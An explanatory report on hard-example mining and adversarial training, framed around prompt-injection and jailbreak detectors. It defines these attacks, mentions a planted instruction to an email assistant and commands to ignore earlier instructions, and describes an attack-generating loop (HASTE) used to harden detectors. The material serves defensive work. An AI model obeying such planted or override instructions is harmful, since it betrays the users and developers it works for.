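# Hard positives and hard negatives in the adversarial training of text classifiers

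## What are hard positives and hard negatives?

Hard positives and hard negatives are the examples that a trained classifier gets wrong, or only just gets right. A binary classifier sorts its inputs into a target class (the positives) and everything else (the negatives). A hard positive is a positive that resembles the negatives, and a hard negative is a negative that resembles the positives. Engineers collect or write such examples and retrain the classifier on them. Retraining on examples altered to make the current model fail is called adversarial training. The technique has long been used in image detection, and more recently in text. Among other uses, it now helps train malicious prompt detectors, classifiers that screen the text going into a large language model and flag attempts to subvert it.

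### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A text classifier gives a string a score between 0 and 1 and flags the text if the score is at or above a threshold. The documentation page for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a small open detector, gives example scores of 0.001 for a short greeting and 1.000 for a direct command to ignore earlier instructions.

The threshold does not have to be 0.5. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same kind of detector from five random starting points and chose the threshold that worked best for each on a validation set. These thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A score of 0.6 may therefore fall above or below the threshold depending on the training run, and it does not mean a 60% chance that the text is an attack.

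A detector can miss an attack (a false negative), which then reaches the language model, or it can block a legitimate request (a false positive). Shire and Kim point out that a false positive does more harm in a detector than in a chatbot, because a chatbot that wrongly refuses can sometimes recover when the user rephrases, whereas text blocked by a detector never reaches the model.

Each error has its own rate:

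$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{malicious prompts flagged}}{\text{all malicious prompts}}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless prompts flagged}}{\text{all harmless prompts}}$$

Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts are malicious. A detector that flags 18 of the 20 has a recall of 90%. If it also flags 49 of the 980 harmless prompts, its false-positive rate is 5%. Harmless prompts are so much more common that even this seemingly small rate makes 49 of the detector's 67 flags false alarms.

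Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so it can raise both recall and the false-positive rate but lower neither. For that reason, developers often quote recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The false-positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless texts are in the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that one open detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the harmless outputs of software tools in one test environment for AI agents (AgentDojo) and 66.9% in another (τ-bench). The flagged outputs contained no instructions; a typical one was a message confirming a password.

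### What a detector is meant to flag

You need to know a text's correct label to tell whether it is a missed attack or a false alarm, and for malicious prompts that label depends on the definition of "malicious", which people dispute.

A jailbreak is an instruction meant to make a language model break its developer's rules. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the model processes for someone else, such as an email it has to summarise. The two often use similar wording, and people confuse the names. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes on the subject, complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. In *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*, he also objected when NIST, the US standards agency, classified jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks.

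A model should refuse an openly harmful request, such as one for a poison recipe. But if the request uses no trick and doesn't try to override the model's instructions, at least two developers would treat it as a negative, meaning that a detector of malicious prompts should not flag it. Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, defines a malicious prompt as one that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. Its positives are attempts to take control of the model, including role-play jailbreaks and indirect injections, and it leaves out toxicity, copyright, personal data and academic dishonesty. Under these definitions, a planted line telling an email assistant to answer in rhyme is a positive, even though it is harmless.

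The choice of definition matters a great deal for hard examples. An injection detector run on a collection of "attacks" that includes bare harmful requests will give many of those requests low scores, which makes them look like excellent hard positives. They are not hard positives, because the collection and the detector follow different definitions, and training on these supposed errors would blur the class that the detector was built to recognise. From here on, "malicious prompt" covers jailbreaks and prompt injections, but not harmful requests that attempt neither.

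Some cases are still hard to label. The same sentence may be an attack in a retrieved web page and a quotation in an article about attacks. Corll lists this confusion of use and mention among his detector's unresolved failures. The detectors that Shire and Kim tested receive a single string and have no memory of earlier requests, so the input may not contain the information needed to label it.

### The definitions, and why hard examples teach more

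A hard positive is a malicious prompt that the detector scores as harmless or nearly so. A hard negative is a harmless prompt that the detector scores as malicious or nearly so. An email that begins "Please ignore my previous message, the meeting is at four" is a good candidate for a hard negative because it shares its verb and object with a common form of attack.

Hardness depends on the model as well as the text, so a text is only a candidate hard example until a model has scored it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports that ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of a set of AgentDojo outputs, while a detector from Horizon-Labs flagged none of them. The outputs flagged by ProtectAI v2 were therefore hard for that model but easy for the other. An example can also stop being hard after one round of training, because training changes the model.

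The reason to go looking for such texts lies in the arithmetic of training. Write $y = 1$ for a malicious prompt and $y = 0$ for a harmless one. The network produces a raw number $s$, and the logistic function squeezes it into the score, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The usual training loss is $-\log p$ for a malicious prompt and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one. Training moves $s$ against the slope of the loss, and the slope comes out very simply. Since $dp/ds = p(1-p)$, a harmless prompt gives

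$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \frac{1}{1-p}\cdot p(1-p) = p,$$

and the same steps for a malicious prompt give $p - 1$. Both cases fit one formula:

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = p - y.$$

Li, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Gradient Harmonized Single-stage Detector*, take the size of this quantity, $|p - y|$, as their measure of how easy or hard an example is. A harmless prompt scored 0.01 pulls on the raw score with a force of 0.01. A harmless prompt scored 0.9 pulls with a force of 0.9, which is 90 times as much. A malicious prompt scored 0.1 pulls just as hard the other way. Near misses count too: a harmless prompt scored 0.45 gets through at a threshold of 0.5, so it is no error, but it still pulls 45 times as hard as the one scored 0.01. (The force levels off at 1, so a harmless prompt scored 0.99 pulls only a tenth harder than one scored 0.9.)

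The pull on the raw score is multiplied by the sensitivity of $s$ to each of the model's weights. That sensitivity differs from text to text, so the factor of 90 is exact for the score but approximate for the weights. For example, in a classifier that adds up one weight per word, a misjudged harmless email lowers the weight of every word it contains, including "ignore". The next real attack that uses "ignore" then gets a slightly lower score too. This is a good reason to collect hard examples of both classes, because hard negatives lower the weights of shared words and only malicious examples raise them again.

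Researchers have long made use of this imbalance in training methods. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) describes an efficient way to measure each example's pull on the model's weights, and suggests using it to sample examples with a stronger pull more often. Without such sampling, easy examples can outweigh hard ones because there are so many more of them. Ten thousand harmless prompts scored 0.01 have a combined pull of 100, while a hundred scored 0.9 have a combined pull of 90. Li and colleagues found an extreme case in object detection, where a single image can yield 100,000 or more candidate boxes, most of them containing only background.

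Li and colleagues also found that very hard examples outnumbered moderately hard ones in a fully trained detector. They treat the very hard examples as outliers and argue that forcing the model to fit them would make it less accurate on the rest. In a text collection, some of the hardest examples are probably labelling mistakes. An attack mislabelled as harmless may score 0.99, and its gradient, which is then close to the maximum, pushes the model in the wrong direction.

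A few hard negatives can greatly reduce the share of attacks a classifier catches at a low false-positive rate. On Meta's private English benchmark, the first Prompt Guard scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt 98.7% of the time, yet its recall at a false-positive rate of 1% was only 21.2%. The top-scoring 1% of harmless prompts outscored nearly four fifths of the attacks, so a threshold high enough to let most of those prompts through also let through most of the attacks. The second version ranked pairs correctly 99.8% of the time, only slightly more often, but its recall at the same false-positive rate rose to 97.5%. These results suggest that the first version's errors came largely from a small group of high-scoring harmless prompts. They are not evidence for training on hard examples, because Meta credits the improvement to a new loss function that penalises overconfidence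 on harmless prompts.

### The true boundary and the model's boundary

Calling a hard example "borderline" is ambiguous because there are two boundaries. The true boundary separates the classes according to the correct labels, while the model's boundary is where a trained classifier's score equals the threshold. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two. Because text is discrete rather than continuous, the paper defines a boundary as a division of all possible inputs into labels. The neighbourhood of a text is then every input within some small distance of it, together with the labels of those inputs.

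A text near one boundary is not necessarily near the other. A text is close to the true boundary if a small edit would change its correct label, and close to the model's boundary if its score is close to the threshold. The email about the four o'clock meeting is close to the true boundary, since changing a few words would turn it into an order to whatever assistant reads the mailbox. A detector may still give it a score of 0.98, which is wrong and far from the threshold. A search for hard examples among scores around 0.5 would miss this email. Finding it requires comparing scores with correct labels.

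The password confirmation that ProtectAI v2 flagged, by contrast, contains no instruction, so it is not near the true boundary. It is a hard negative only because the model's boundary is in the wrong place.

Gardner and colleagues trace such misplacement to systematic gaps in the data. In one well-known collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to tell whether the first sentence implies the second, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs labeled "implies". A model can use those words as a shortcut, a feature that separates the classes in the training data but is not what the label means. Test data drawn from the same collection has the same gap, so it will not expose the fault.

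### Two ways to build a hard example

One can wait for a classifier to make mistakes, or one can construct texts on which it is likely to make them. Construction works in two ways. A label-preserving change alters the surface of a text and keeps its correct label. A label-flipping edit alters as little as possible and changes the correct label. A classifier that picks out complaints among messages to a shop will do as an illustration of both:

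| Method | Starting text | New text | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving change | "The kettle broke and I want a refund." (complaint) | "The kettle has given up, so kindly return what I paid." (complaint) | Hard positive, if the score drops |
| Label-preserving change | "The kettle works and I am keeping it." (no complaint) | "The kettle has not broken and I do not want a refund." (no complaint) | Hard negative, if the score rises |
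| Label-flipping edit | "The lid fits perfectly." (no complaint) | "The lid fits poorly." (complaint) | Hard positive, if the score stays low |
| Label-flipping edit | "My refund has still not arrived." (complaint) | "My refund has just arrived." (no complaint) | Hard negative, if the score stays high |

Label-preserving changes expose a classifier whose score moves when it shouldn't, while label-flipping edits expose one whose score doesn't move enough. Gardner and colleagues, whose contrast sets consist mainly of label-flipping edits, call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. They also explain that label-flipping edits are hard to automate because a program that could reliably change a text's true label would, in most cases, already have to be able to do the classification task. Changes meant to preserve the label are easier to produce in bulk, but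 some may alter it without anyone noticing.

### The same words with opposite meanings

At least one research paper reverses these terms. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (Chen, Aranda and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that generates attacks and retrains a detector on the ones it misses. The paper calls a missed attack a "hard negative" and a false alarm a "hard positive". These names seem to follow the classifier's wrong verdict instead of the correct label, since a missed attack is a false negative.

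In object detection, examples are named for their correct label. A negative is a patch of background, and a hard negative is one that the model mistakes for an object. Most work on prompt detectors has inherited this usage. Shire and Kim use "hard-negative" for training examples and "hard-benign" for prompts, both harmless. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses "benign hard negatives" for harmless text that contains trigger words. In this usage, "we trained on hard negatives" describes an attempt to raise fewer false alarms, whereas if examples are named for the model's prediction, it describes an attempt to catch more attacks.

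A third usage comes from contrastive learning, which trains a model to place similar items near each other in a numerical space. Here "positive" and "negative" describe pairs of items, not single items. Two photographs of the same person form a positive pair, and photographs of two different people form a negative pair. A negative pair is hard if the model places its two photographs close together. Chen and colleagues cite the face-recognition system FaceNet, which selects hard negatives in this way, as a forerunner of their method.

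The rest of this report names hard examples by their correct label. A hard positive is a malicious prompt that the classifier scores too low, and a hard negative is a harmless prompt that it scores too high. The "hard negatives" in HASTE are malicious prompts, so this report calls them hard positives.

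## How did training on a classifier's own mistakes begin, and when does it fail?

Training a classifier on its own mistakes dates from at least the mid-1990s, when researchers were building programs to find faces in photographs. These programs slid a small window over an image, at several sizes, and classified every patch as a face or a non-face.

### Collecting false alarms

Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, trained a detector of this kind on 4,150 faces. They had only a few small portrait collections, so they used every frontal face they could get and added mirror images and slightly rotated copies. With non-faces they had the opposite problem. Any square patch that isn't a face counts as one, and a handful of photographs yields more of them than a 1994 computer could store. They chose which to keep with what they called a "boot-strap"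 strategy:

1. Start with a small and possibly incomplete set of non-faces.
2. Train the classifier on the faces and the current non-faces.
3. Run the detector on random images, collect every non-face that it marks as a face, and add those patches to the non-faces.
4. Return to step 2.

If the images in step 3 contain no faces, every detection is an error, so nobody has to label the detections.

The training set ended up with 43,166 non-faces, about ten for every face. The detector found 96.3% of the faces in 301 good portraits, with 3 false detections, and 79.9% of the 149 faces in 23 more varied images, with 5 false detections. It's hard to say how much the loop contributed to these results, since none of Sung and Poggio's comparisons left it out. But one comparison suggests that near misses are useful. The classifier worked from a patch's distances to six typical face patterns and six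 typical non-face patterns. The non-face patterns lay in and around the region that faces occupy. When Sung and Poggio used twelve face patterns instead, detection on the varied images fell to 69.6% and false detections rose from 5 to 74.

Sung and Poggio also tried a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new patch the label of the most similar training patch. It found only 65.1% of the faces in the portraits. They attributed this to the ten-to-one ratio of non-faces to faces, because a face near the boundary between the classes will probably have a non-face as its closest neighbour. Their neural network handled the same data, but the result is an early sign that adding many hard negatives can lower recall. Sung and Poggio noted that the same loop could also collect missed faces.

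In *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, Rowley, Baluja and Kanade used the method to train neural networks that examined image windows directly. They added false detections to the training set as training went on. The method appealed to them because nobody had to pick non-faces by hand to represent every possible non-face image.

### Keeping the hard examples and dropping the easy ones

The method spread from faces to other objects. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) reports that Dalal and Triggs (2005) used it to train a pedestrian detector. The procedure is to train on the pedestrians and an initial sample of background patches, search the background images for false alarms, and train again with the false alarms included. This was a rule of thumb, as nobody had shown that the final model would match one trained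 on every background patch at once.

Felzenszwalb and colleagues (2010) supplied a proof for the type of classifier that Dalal and Triggs had used, the support vector machine. In its simplest form it computes a raw score $f(x)$ by adding up weighted features. Write $y = +1$ for an object and $y = -1$ for background. The loss on one example is then

$$\max(0,\; 1 - y f(x)).$$

A background patch with a raw score of −3 has $y f(x) = 3$ and a loss of exactly zero. A patch with a raw score of −0.4 is also on the correct side, but its loss is 0.6 because it isn't far enough from the boundary. Felzenszwalb and colleagues call an example hard if $y f(x) < 1$ and easy if $y f(x) > 1$, so their hard examples include near misses as well as errors. Their procedure keeps a working set that can shrink as well as grow:

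1. Train the classifier to its optimum on the working set.
2. Find the hard examples in the full collection. If the working set already contains all of them, stop.
3. Remove easy examples from the working set.
4. Add at least one hard example that the working set lacks, and return to step 1.

When the loop stops, every example outside the working set has zero loss. Putting those examples back would add nothing to the total, so the model that is best for the working set is also best for the whole collection. The loop must stop at some point because the lowest achievable loss rises each time the working set changes. No working set can therefore come up twice, and there are only finitely many of them. (In practice Felzenszwalb and colleagues ran a fixed number of rounds to save time.)

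This guarantee doesn't carry over to most neural text classifiers. It requires easy examples to have a loss of exactly zero, but under the logarithmic loss of the previous section, even the easiest examples affect the model slightly. Removing them changes the solution, and the model may then misclassify some of them. Shrivastava and colleagues say that engineers usually ran the older loop only once for neural networks, with no proof that it would converge.

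### Choosing hard examples inside every batch

By 2016 the leading object detectors had stopped using these loops. A deep network learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of examples, hundreds of thousands of times. The older loops pause training while a fixed model searches for errors, which would have made training far too slow.

Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that the search could take place within a single batch. Their baseline detector, Fast R-CNN, classifies about 2,000 candidate regions in each image but normally trains on a sample of 64 of them. Their method, online hard example mining, replaces the sampling:

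1. Run the shared part of the network over the image once.
2. Compute the loss on every candidate region with the current weights.
3. Take the region with the highest loss, discard any others that overlap it heavily, take the next highest, and so on up to 64.
4. Update the weights using only those regions, then go on to the next batch.

Step 3 removes overlapping regions because they show nearly the same thing, so the method would otherwise count one mistake several times. A text collection full of near-copies of one prompt could cause the same problem, though one would have to measure overlap in wording instead.

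The standard measure of accuracy in object detection is mean average precision. Average precision summarises, for one kind of object, the share of detections that are correct as the detector finds more of the objects, and the mean is taken over all kinds. Online mining raised mean average precision from 67.2% to 69.9% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with twenty kinds of object, and from 65.7% to 69.8% on the 2012 edition. On the larger and harder COCO benchmark, it raised the score from 19.7% to 22.6% under a stricter version of the measure.

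Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether hard examples might dominate training without being selected, since each easy example has so little effect. They trained on 2,048 regions per batch instead of 128, with a retuned learning rate. Accuracy on the 2007 benchmark reached 68.7%, which was more than half of the gain, without any selection by difficulty. Choosing the hardest 128 added another 1.2 points. This fits the arithmetic in the previous section, where enough easy examples together outweighed the hard ones.

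The experiments also compared measuring which examples were hard with guessing. The usual recipe for training Fast R-CNN used a background region only if it overlapped an object by at least 10%, on the theory that such regions were confusing. Shrivastava and colleagues found that this rule left out some rare but important background regions that the network got wrong. Picking harmless prompts for training because they contain the word "ignore" is a similar guess, and it will miss false alarms with other causes, such as the password confirmation in the previous section.

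Online mining selects examples from both classes. Ordinary training had needed a fixed ratio of one object region to three background regions, and accuracy fell by about 3 points without it. Online mining made the ratio unnecessary because the loss on a neglected class rises until its examples are selected. It also slowed training. For the larger of the two networks tested, a training step took 1.00 seconds instead of 0.57.

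The gains were also uneven. On the 2007 benchmark, average precision rose from 37.8% to 46.5% for bottles but fell from 74.6% to 71.2% for aeroplanes. Shrivastava and colleagues do not explain why. Checking each kind of attack separately would help anyone who mines errors for a prompt detector, since a better average can hide a loss of this size.

### Making positives that are too rare to find

Mining can only find examples that the collection already contains. This is seldom a problem for negatives, because every new photograph adds thousands of background patches. But a hard positive has to show the right object under unusual conditions, and somebody has to photograph it and mark where it is. Sung and Poggio's detector missed the face of Geordi, a *Star Trek* character with an opaque visor over his eyes, because his face differed too much from those in the training set, and running the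 detector on more landscapes would not have helped.

Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta (2017), in *A-Fast-RCNN*, argue that collecting more pictures doesn't really solve the problem, because some obstructions are too rare. Cars are often parked in front of other cars, but even a large collection may contain no picture of an air conditioner in front of a car. Training a program to generate realistic pictures of the rare cases would itself require examples of them. Wang et al. therefore altered the objects they already had.

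They did this inside the network, on the grid of features that Fast R-CNN computes for each region, which is much easier than generating pixels. (It also differs from pixel-level adversarial examples, which alter the image itself.) They trained a second network, the adversary, alongside the detector. If $X$ stands for an object's features, $A(X)$ for the altered features, $F_c$ for the detector's class output and $C$ for the correct class, the adversary's loss is

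$$L_A = -L_{\text{softmax}}(F_c(A(X)),\, C).$$

This loss is the detector's classification loss with the sign reversed, so an alteration that raises one lowers the other. The correct class $C$ does not change, so the alteration is label-preserving.

One adversary imitated obstructions by blanking out parts of an object's feature grid. To prepare it, Wang and colleagues blanked out a ninth of the grid at a time, in every position, and trained the adversary to predict which position raised the detector's loss the most. During joint training, the program blanked out a third of the grid, choosing cells at random from the half that the adversary rated highest, and the detector trained on the damaged features. Masks that caused a large drop in the detector's score became new training targets for the adversary, which had to find other weak spots as the detector improved.

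Another adversary rotated parts of the features to imitate deformed objects. Wang and colleagues found it very important to limit the rotation to 10 degrees in either direction. Without a limit, the adversary could turn objects upside down, which in most cases makes them hardest to recognise. The label would still be correct, but the detector would be training on a view that rarely occurs.

Adversarial training raised mean average precision over ordinary Fast R-CNN by 2.3 points on the 2007 benchmark and 2.6 points on the 2012 one. Malicious prompts, like objects, can take rare forms that are missing from existing data. Harmless text is abundant, but an attack in an unusual style may not appear in any collection until somebody writes it. Text has no equivalent of the 10-degree limit on rotation, so a rewrite that changes too much may no longer be an attack.

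### Why the very hardest examples can ruin training

The rotation limit is one case where the most difficult example was not the most useful one. Face recognition offers a starker case. *FaceNet* (2015) applies the contrastive learning of the previous section to it, with a network that turns each image $x$ into a point $f(x)$ on a sphere of radius 1. Training uses triplets: an anchor $x^a$, a positive $x^p$ showing the same person, and a negative $x^n$ showing somebody else. The loss on a triplet is

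$$\max\left(0,\; \|f(x^a)-f(x^p)\|^2 - \|f(x^a)-f(x^n)\|^2 + \alpha\right).$$

The triplet loss is zero once the negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by at least the margin $\alpha$. Most random triplets soon reach that point and no longer change the network, so the training procedure has to select harder ones.

*Deep Metric Learning via Facility Location* (2016) restates FaceNet's rule as picking a "semi-hard" negative, one that is only slightly farther from the anchor than the positive is. The more obvious choice would be the negative closest to the anchor. The table gives the loss for three possible negatives, before and after the network moves all its points closer together. It assumes a margin of 0.2 and a positive that starts at a squared distance of 0.5 from the anchor.

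| Negative | Squared distance from anchor | Loss now | Loss if all squared distances halve | Loss if all points coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Semi-hard | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Easy | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

With the hardest negatives, the network can reduce the loss by mapping every face to the same point, instead of pulling the positive closer and pushing the negative away. It then can't tell any faces apart, and training stalls at a loss of 0.2 because the gradient with respect to the anchor's position, $2(f(x^n) - f(x^p))$, is zero when the positive and negative coincide. A semi-hard negative counteracts this collapse because its loss rises as the points converge.

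The danger of choosing the hardest negatives is greatest early in training, when the embeddings are almost random and at least one other person's face is nearly always closer to the anchor than the positive is. Larger batches bring the closest negative even closer, but FaceNet needed batches of about 1,800 images to find enough good negatives. It therefore also needed a rule against choosing the most extreme ones.

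A detector that scores each prompt separately has no distances to collapse, but its scores can collapse in a similar way. Suppose it is trained only on attacks it scores 0.1 and harmless prompts it scores 0.9, and its features don't distinguish the two groups. Each example has a loss of $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$. The detector could reduce that to 0.69 by scoring every text 0.5, without learning to separate attacks from harmless prompts. Easy examples in the same batch prevent this, because scoring them 0.5 would raise their loss from almost zero to 0.69.

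### When a mined negative is really a positive

The hardest examples can also do harm because their labels may be wrong, and mining raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 texts labeled harmless, of which 200 are attacks. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% flags 180 of the attacks and 499 of the 99,800 harmless texts. If all the flagged texts are mined as hard negatives, 27% of them have the wrong label, compared with 0.2% of the whole collection. A better detector with the same recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags only about 100 harmless texts, which raises the share of wrong labels to 64%.

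Researchers ran into this problem in dense text retrieval, where a network turns questions and passages into points in space and answers a question by finding the nearest passages. Training requires passages that look relevant but don't answer the question. Researchers naturally look for them near the top of the network's own results, leaving out the passages that annotators marked as correct. But annotators mark only some of the correct passages. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey of the field, explains that a passage near the top is more likely than others to be an unlabelled correct answer. Retrieval researchers call these passages "false negatives", but that term means missed attacks elsewhere in this report, so "mislabelled negatives" is clearer here.

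*RocketQA* (2020) describes a way to filter the hard negatives used to train a search network. The network is a bi-encoder, which processes questions and passages separately, so it can process millions of passages in advance. A cross-encoder reads a question and a passage together, which is slower but more accurate. RocketQA retrieves the top passages with the bi-encoder, scores them with the cross-encoder, and then trains the bi-encoder using as hard negatives only the passages that the cross-encoder confidently rates as irrelevant.

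The paper measured the share of passages that the filter removed at each rank on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions. It predicted more mislabelled negatives at "lower ranks", which presumably means low rank numbers, at the top of the list. Filtered negatives improved the bi-encoder, but according to the summary in *Condenser* (2021), its performance dropped a lot with unfiltered ones.

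*Condenser*, which introduced a different way of preparing a retrieval network, reports the opposite result. Its network improved when trained on unfiltered mined negatives. So did an ordinary BERT network, a widely used language model, when given the same negatives, and the paper notes that this contradicts RocketQA's finding. It tentatively suggests that the Condenser network had mined better negatives. That is possible, but by the arithmetic above, a better retriever should also bring up more unlabelled answers. Perhaps the useful negatives helped more than the mislabelled ones hurt. Counting the mislabelled passages in both sets would help to explain the difference. The count would be worth having because, according to *Condenser*, relabelling with a cross-encoder takes thousands of times as much computation as mining.

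It takes fewer resources to avoid the highest-ranked candidates. The 2022 survey describes SimANS, a method that samples negatives ranked near the known correct passages, neither too hard nor too easy. Its developers found such negatives more informative and less likely to be mislabelled. FaceNet's semi-hard rule is similar, but it guards against collapse, which can happen even when every label is correct. More recent work uses large language models as judges. According to *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026), a multilingual collection of questions and answers, Thakur and colleagues used them to relabel training data. It also reports that Tirskikh and colleagues removed mislabelled negatives more effectively by asking a model directly whether a candidate was relevant than by using a cut-off on retrieval scores.

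Text classification has an advantage over retrieval here, since its training examples normally all have labels. In *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024) used these labels to help detect implicit hate speech, which expresses hatred without openly hateful words. Classifiers for this task often wrongly flag a text just because it names a group. For each training text, or anchor, the method goes through a queue of recently processed texts and discards those with the same label. It then multiplies each remaining text's similarity to the anchor by the model's estimate of the probability that the text belongs to the anchor's class. The texts with the highest products are the hard negatives, and the network learns to move them away from the anchor while learning to classify.

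Kim and colleagues trained BERT on one collection of tweets and tested it on held-out tweets from that collection and on three other collections. They measured macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results. Across the four test sets, ordinary training averaged 62.26, contrastive training without selected hard negatives 63.76, and their method 65.56. Their method's gain over ordinary training was 0.9 points on the held-out tweets and between 2.4 and 5.8 points on the other collections. This suggests that the hard negatives made the model rely less on peculiarities of its training data, but the method also added the queue, so selection may not account for the whole gain.

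Discarding texts with the same label as the anchor only works if the labels are right. If an annotator has marked a hateful text as harmless, it isn't discarded when the anchor is hateful, and it ranks at the top of the list of hard negatives because it resembles the anchor and the model rates it as hateful.

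## How does adversarial training rewrite a text without changing its label?

The occlusion network in *A-Fast-RCNN* made objects harder to recognise without changing what they were. Adversarial training can do the same with any kind of example if we know which changes preserve the label. Identifying those changes is fairly easy for images but is the main difficulty for text.

### The min–max objective

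Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an example drawn from the data $D$, $y$ for its correct label, $L$ for the loss and $S$ for the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum selects the change that raises the current model's loss the most, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to lower the average of these worst losses.

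The formula keeps the label $y$ fixed, so it only makes sense if no change in $S$ alters the correct label. For images, $S$ usually allows each pixel's value to change by at most $\varepsilon$. This limit has to be small because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a quick way to approximate the inner maximum. Their fast gradient sign method moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

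$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

A linear classifier with weights $w = (2, -1, 3)$ gives the positive example $x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1)$ a raw score of $1.0 - 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1$, which the logistic function turns into a probability of $p = 0.75$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $(p-y)\,w$, where $y = 1$ is the label. Since $p - y$ is negative, the loss rises when each feature moves against the sign of its weight. Moving each feature by $\varepsilon = 0.2$ in that direction changes the example to $(0.3, 0.4, -0.1)$. The raw score falls to $0.6 - 0.4 - 0.3 = -0.1$ and the probability to 0.475, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier labels the example negative.

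No feature moved by more than 0.2, but the raw score fell by $0.2 \times (2+1+3) = 1.2$. In general, the score falls by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of features. In an image of 10,000 pixels with an average absolute weight of 0.02, moving each pixel by 0.01 shifts the raw score by 2, whereas random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

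Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST's handwritten digits. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. The same kind of network misclassified 17.9% after training on a mixture of clean and altered digits, with new alterations computed against the current weights. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error at 86% to 90%. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as hard example mining among noisy inputs, because it uses only the noise that makes inputs hard for the model to classify.

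A single step can miss the worst change, and a network can learn to resist that step and nothing else. Mądry and colleagues found this happening when $\varepsilon$ was large. They therefore took many small steps and, after each one, moved the result back inside the allowed set if it had strayed out. This procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Later work softened their verdict on the cheaper method: Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, report that a single step works as well as PGD if it starts from a random point.)

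The PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. A network trained only on clean photographs reached 95.2% on clean images, so PGD training lowered accuracy on them. Mądry and colleagues explain that the model's boundary has to go around a small box of altered images at every training point, which takes a more complicated boundary and a larger network. Their smallest networks assigned every image to the same class when trained with PGD.

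### What breaks when the input is text

A word such as "film" can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. The gradient may show which direction to move the word's embedding to raise the loss, but usually no other word's embedding lies exactly in that direction.

Text also has no equivalent of the distance $\varepsilon$. Changing one letter turns "now" into "not", which can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording may leave the label unchanged. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, observe that two different texts are never indistinguishable the way two images can be. Even preserving the meaning doesn't always preserve the label. If the task is to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label.

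There are too many possible rewrites to search exhaustively. If each of $N$ words has $M$ possible replacements, there are $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered texts. A 20-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has about 3.7 quadrillion.

Some researchers leave the words unchanged and alter the vectors that represent them inside the network. Others search for real replacement words, using shortcuts to keep the computation manageable.

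### Moving the word vectors

A neural text classifier begins by turning each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and these numbers can change by small amounts. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied the image method there:

1. Look up the embedding of every word and join them into one long vector $s$.
2. Compute $g$, the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to $s$.
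3. Set $r = -\varepsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$, a step of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers this probability fastest.
4. Train on the loss at $s$ plus the loss at $s + r$, with the same label for both.

They also rescaled the embeddings to a fixed spread, because otherwise the network could have made its vectors so long that a step of length $\varepsilon$ no longer mattered.

On IMDB, a collection of 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, accuracy was 92.6% with ordinary training, 92.8% with random shifts of the embeddings and 93.8% with adversarial training. A variant called virtual adversarial training penalises any difference between the model's outputs on the original and shifted vectors. It needs no labels, so it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, and it reached 94.1%. On the short snippets of the Rotten Tomatoes collection, however, it lowered accuracy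 from 82.1% to 80.9%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on unlabelled text overwhelmed the loss on the few short labelled sentences.

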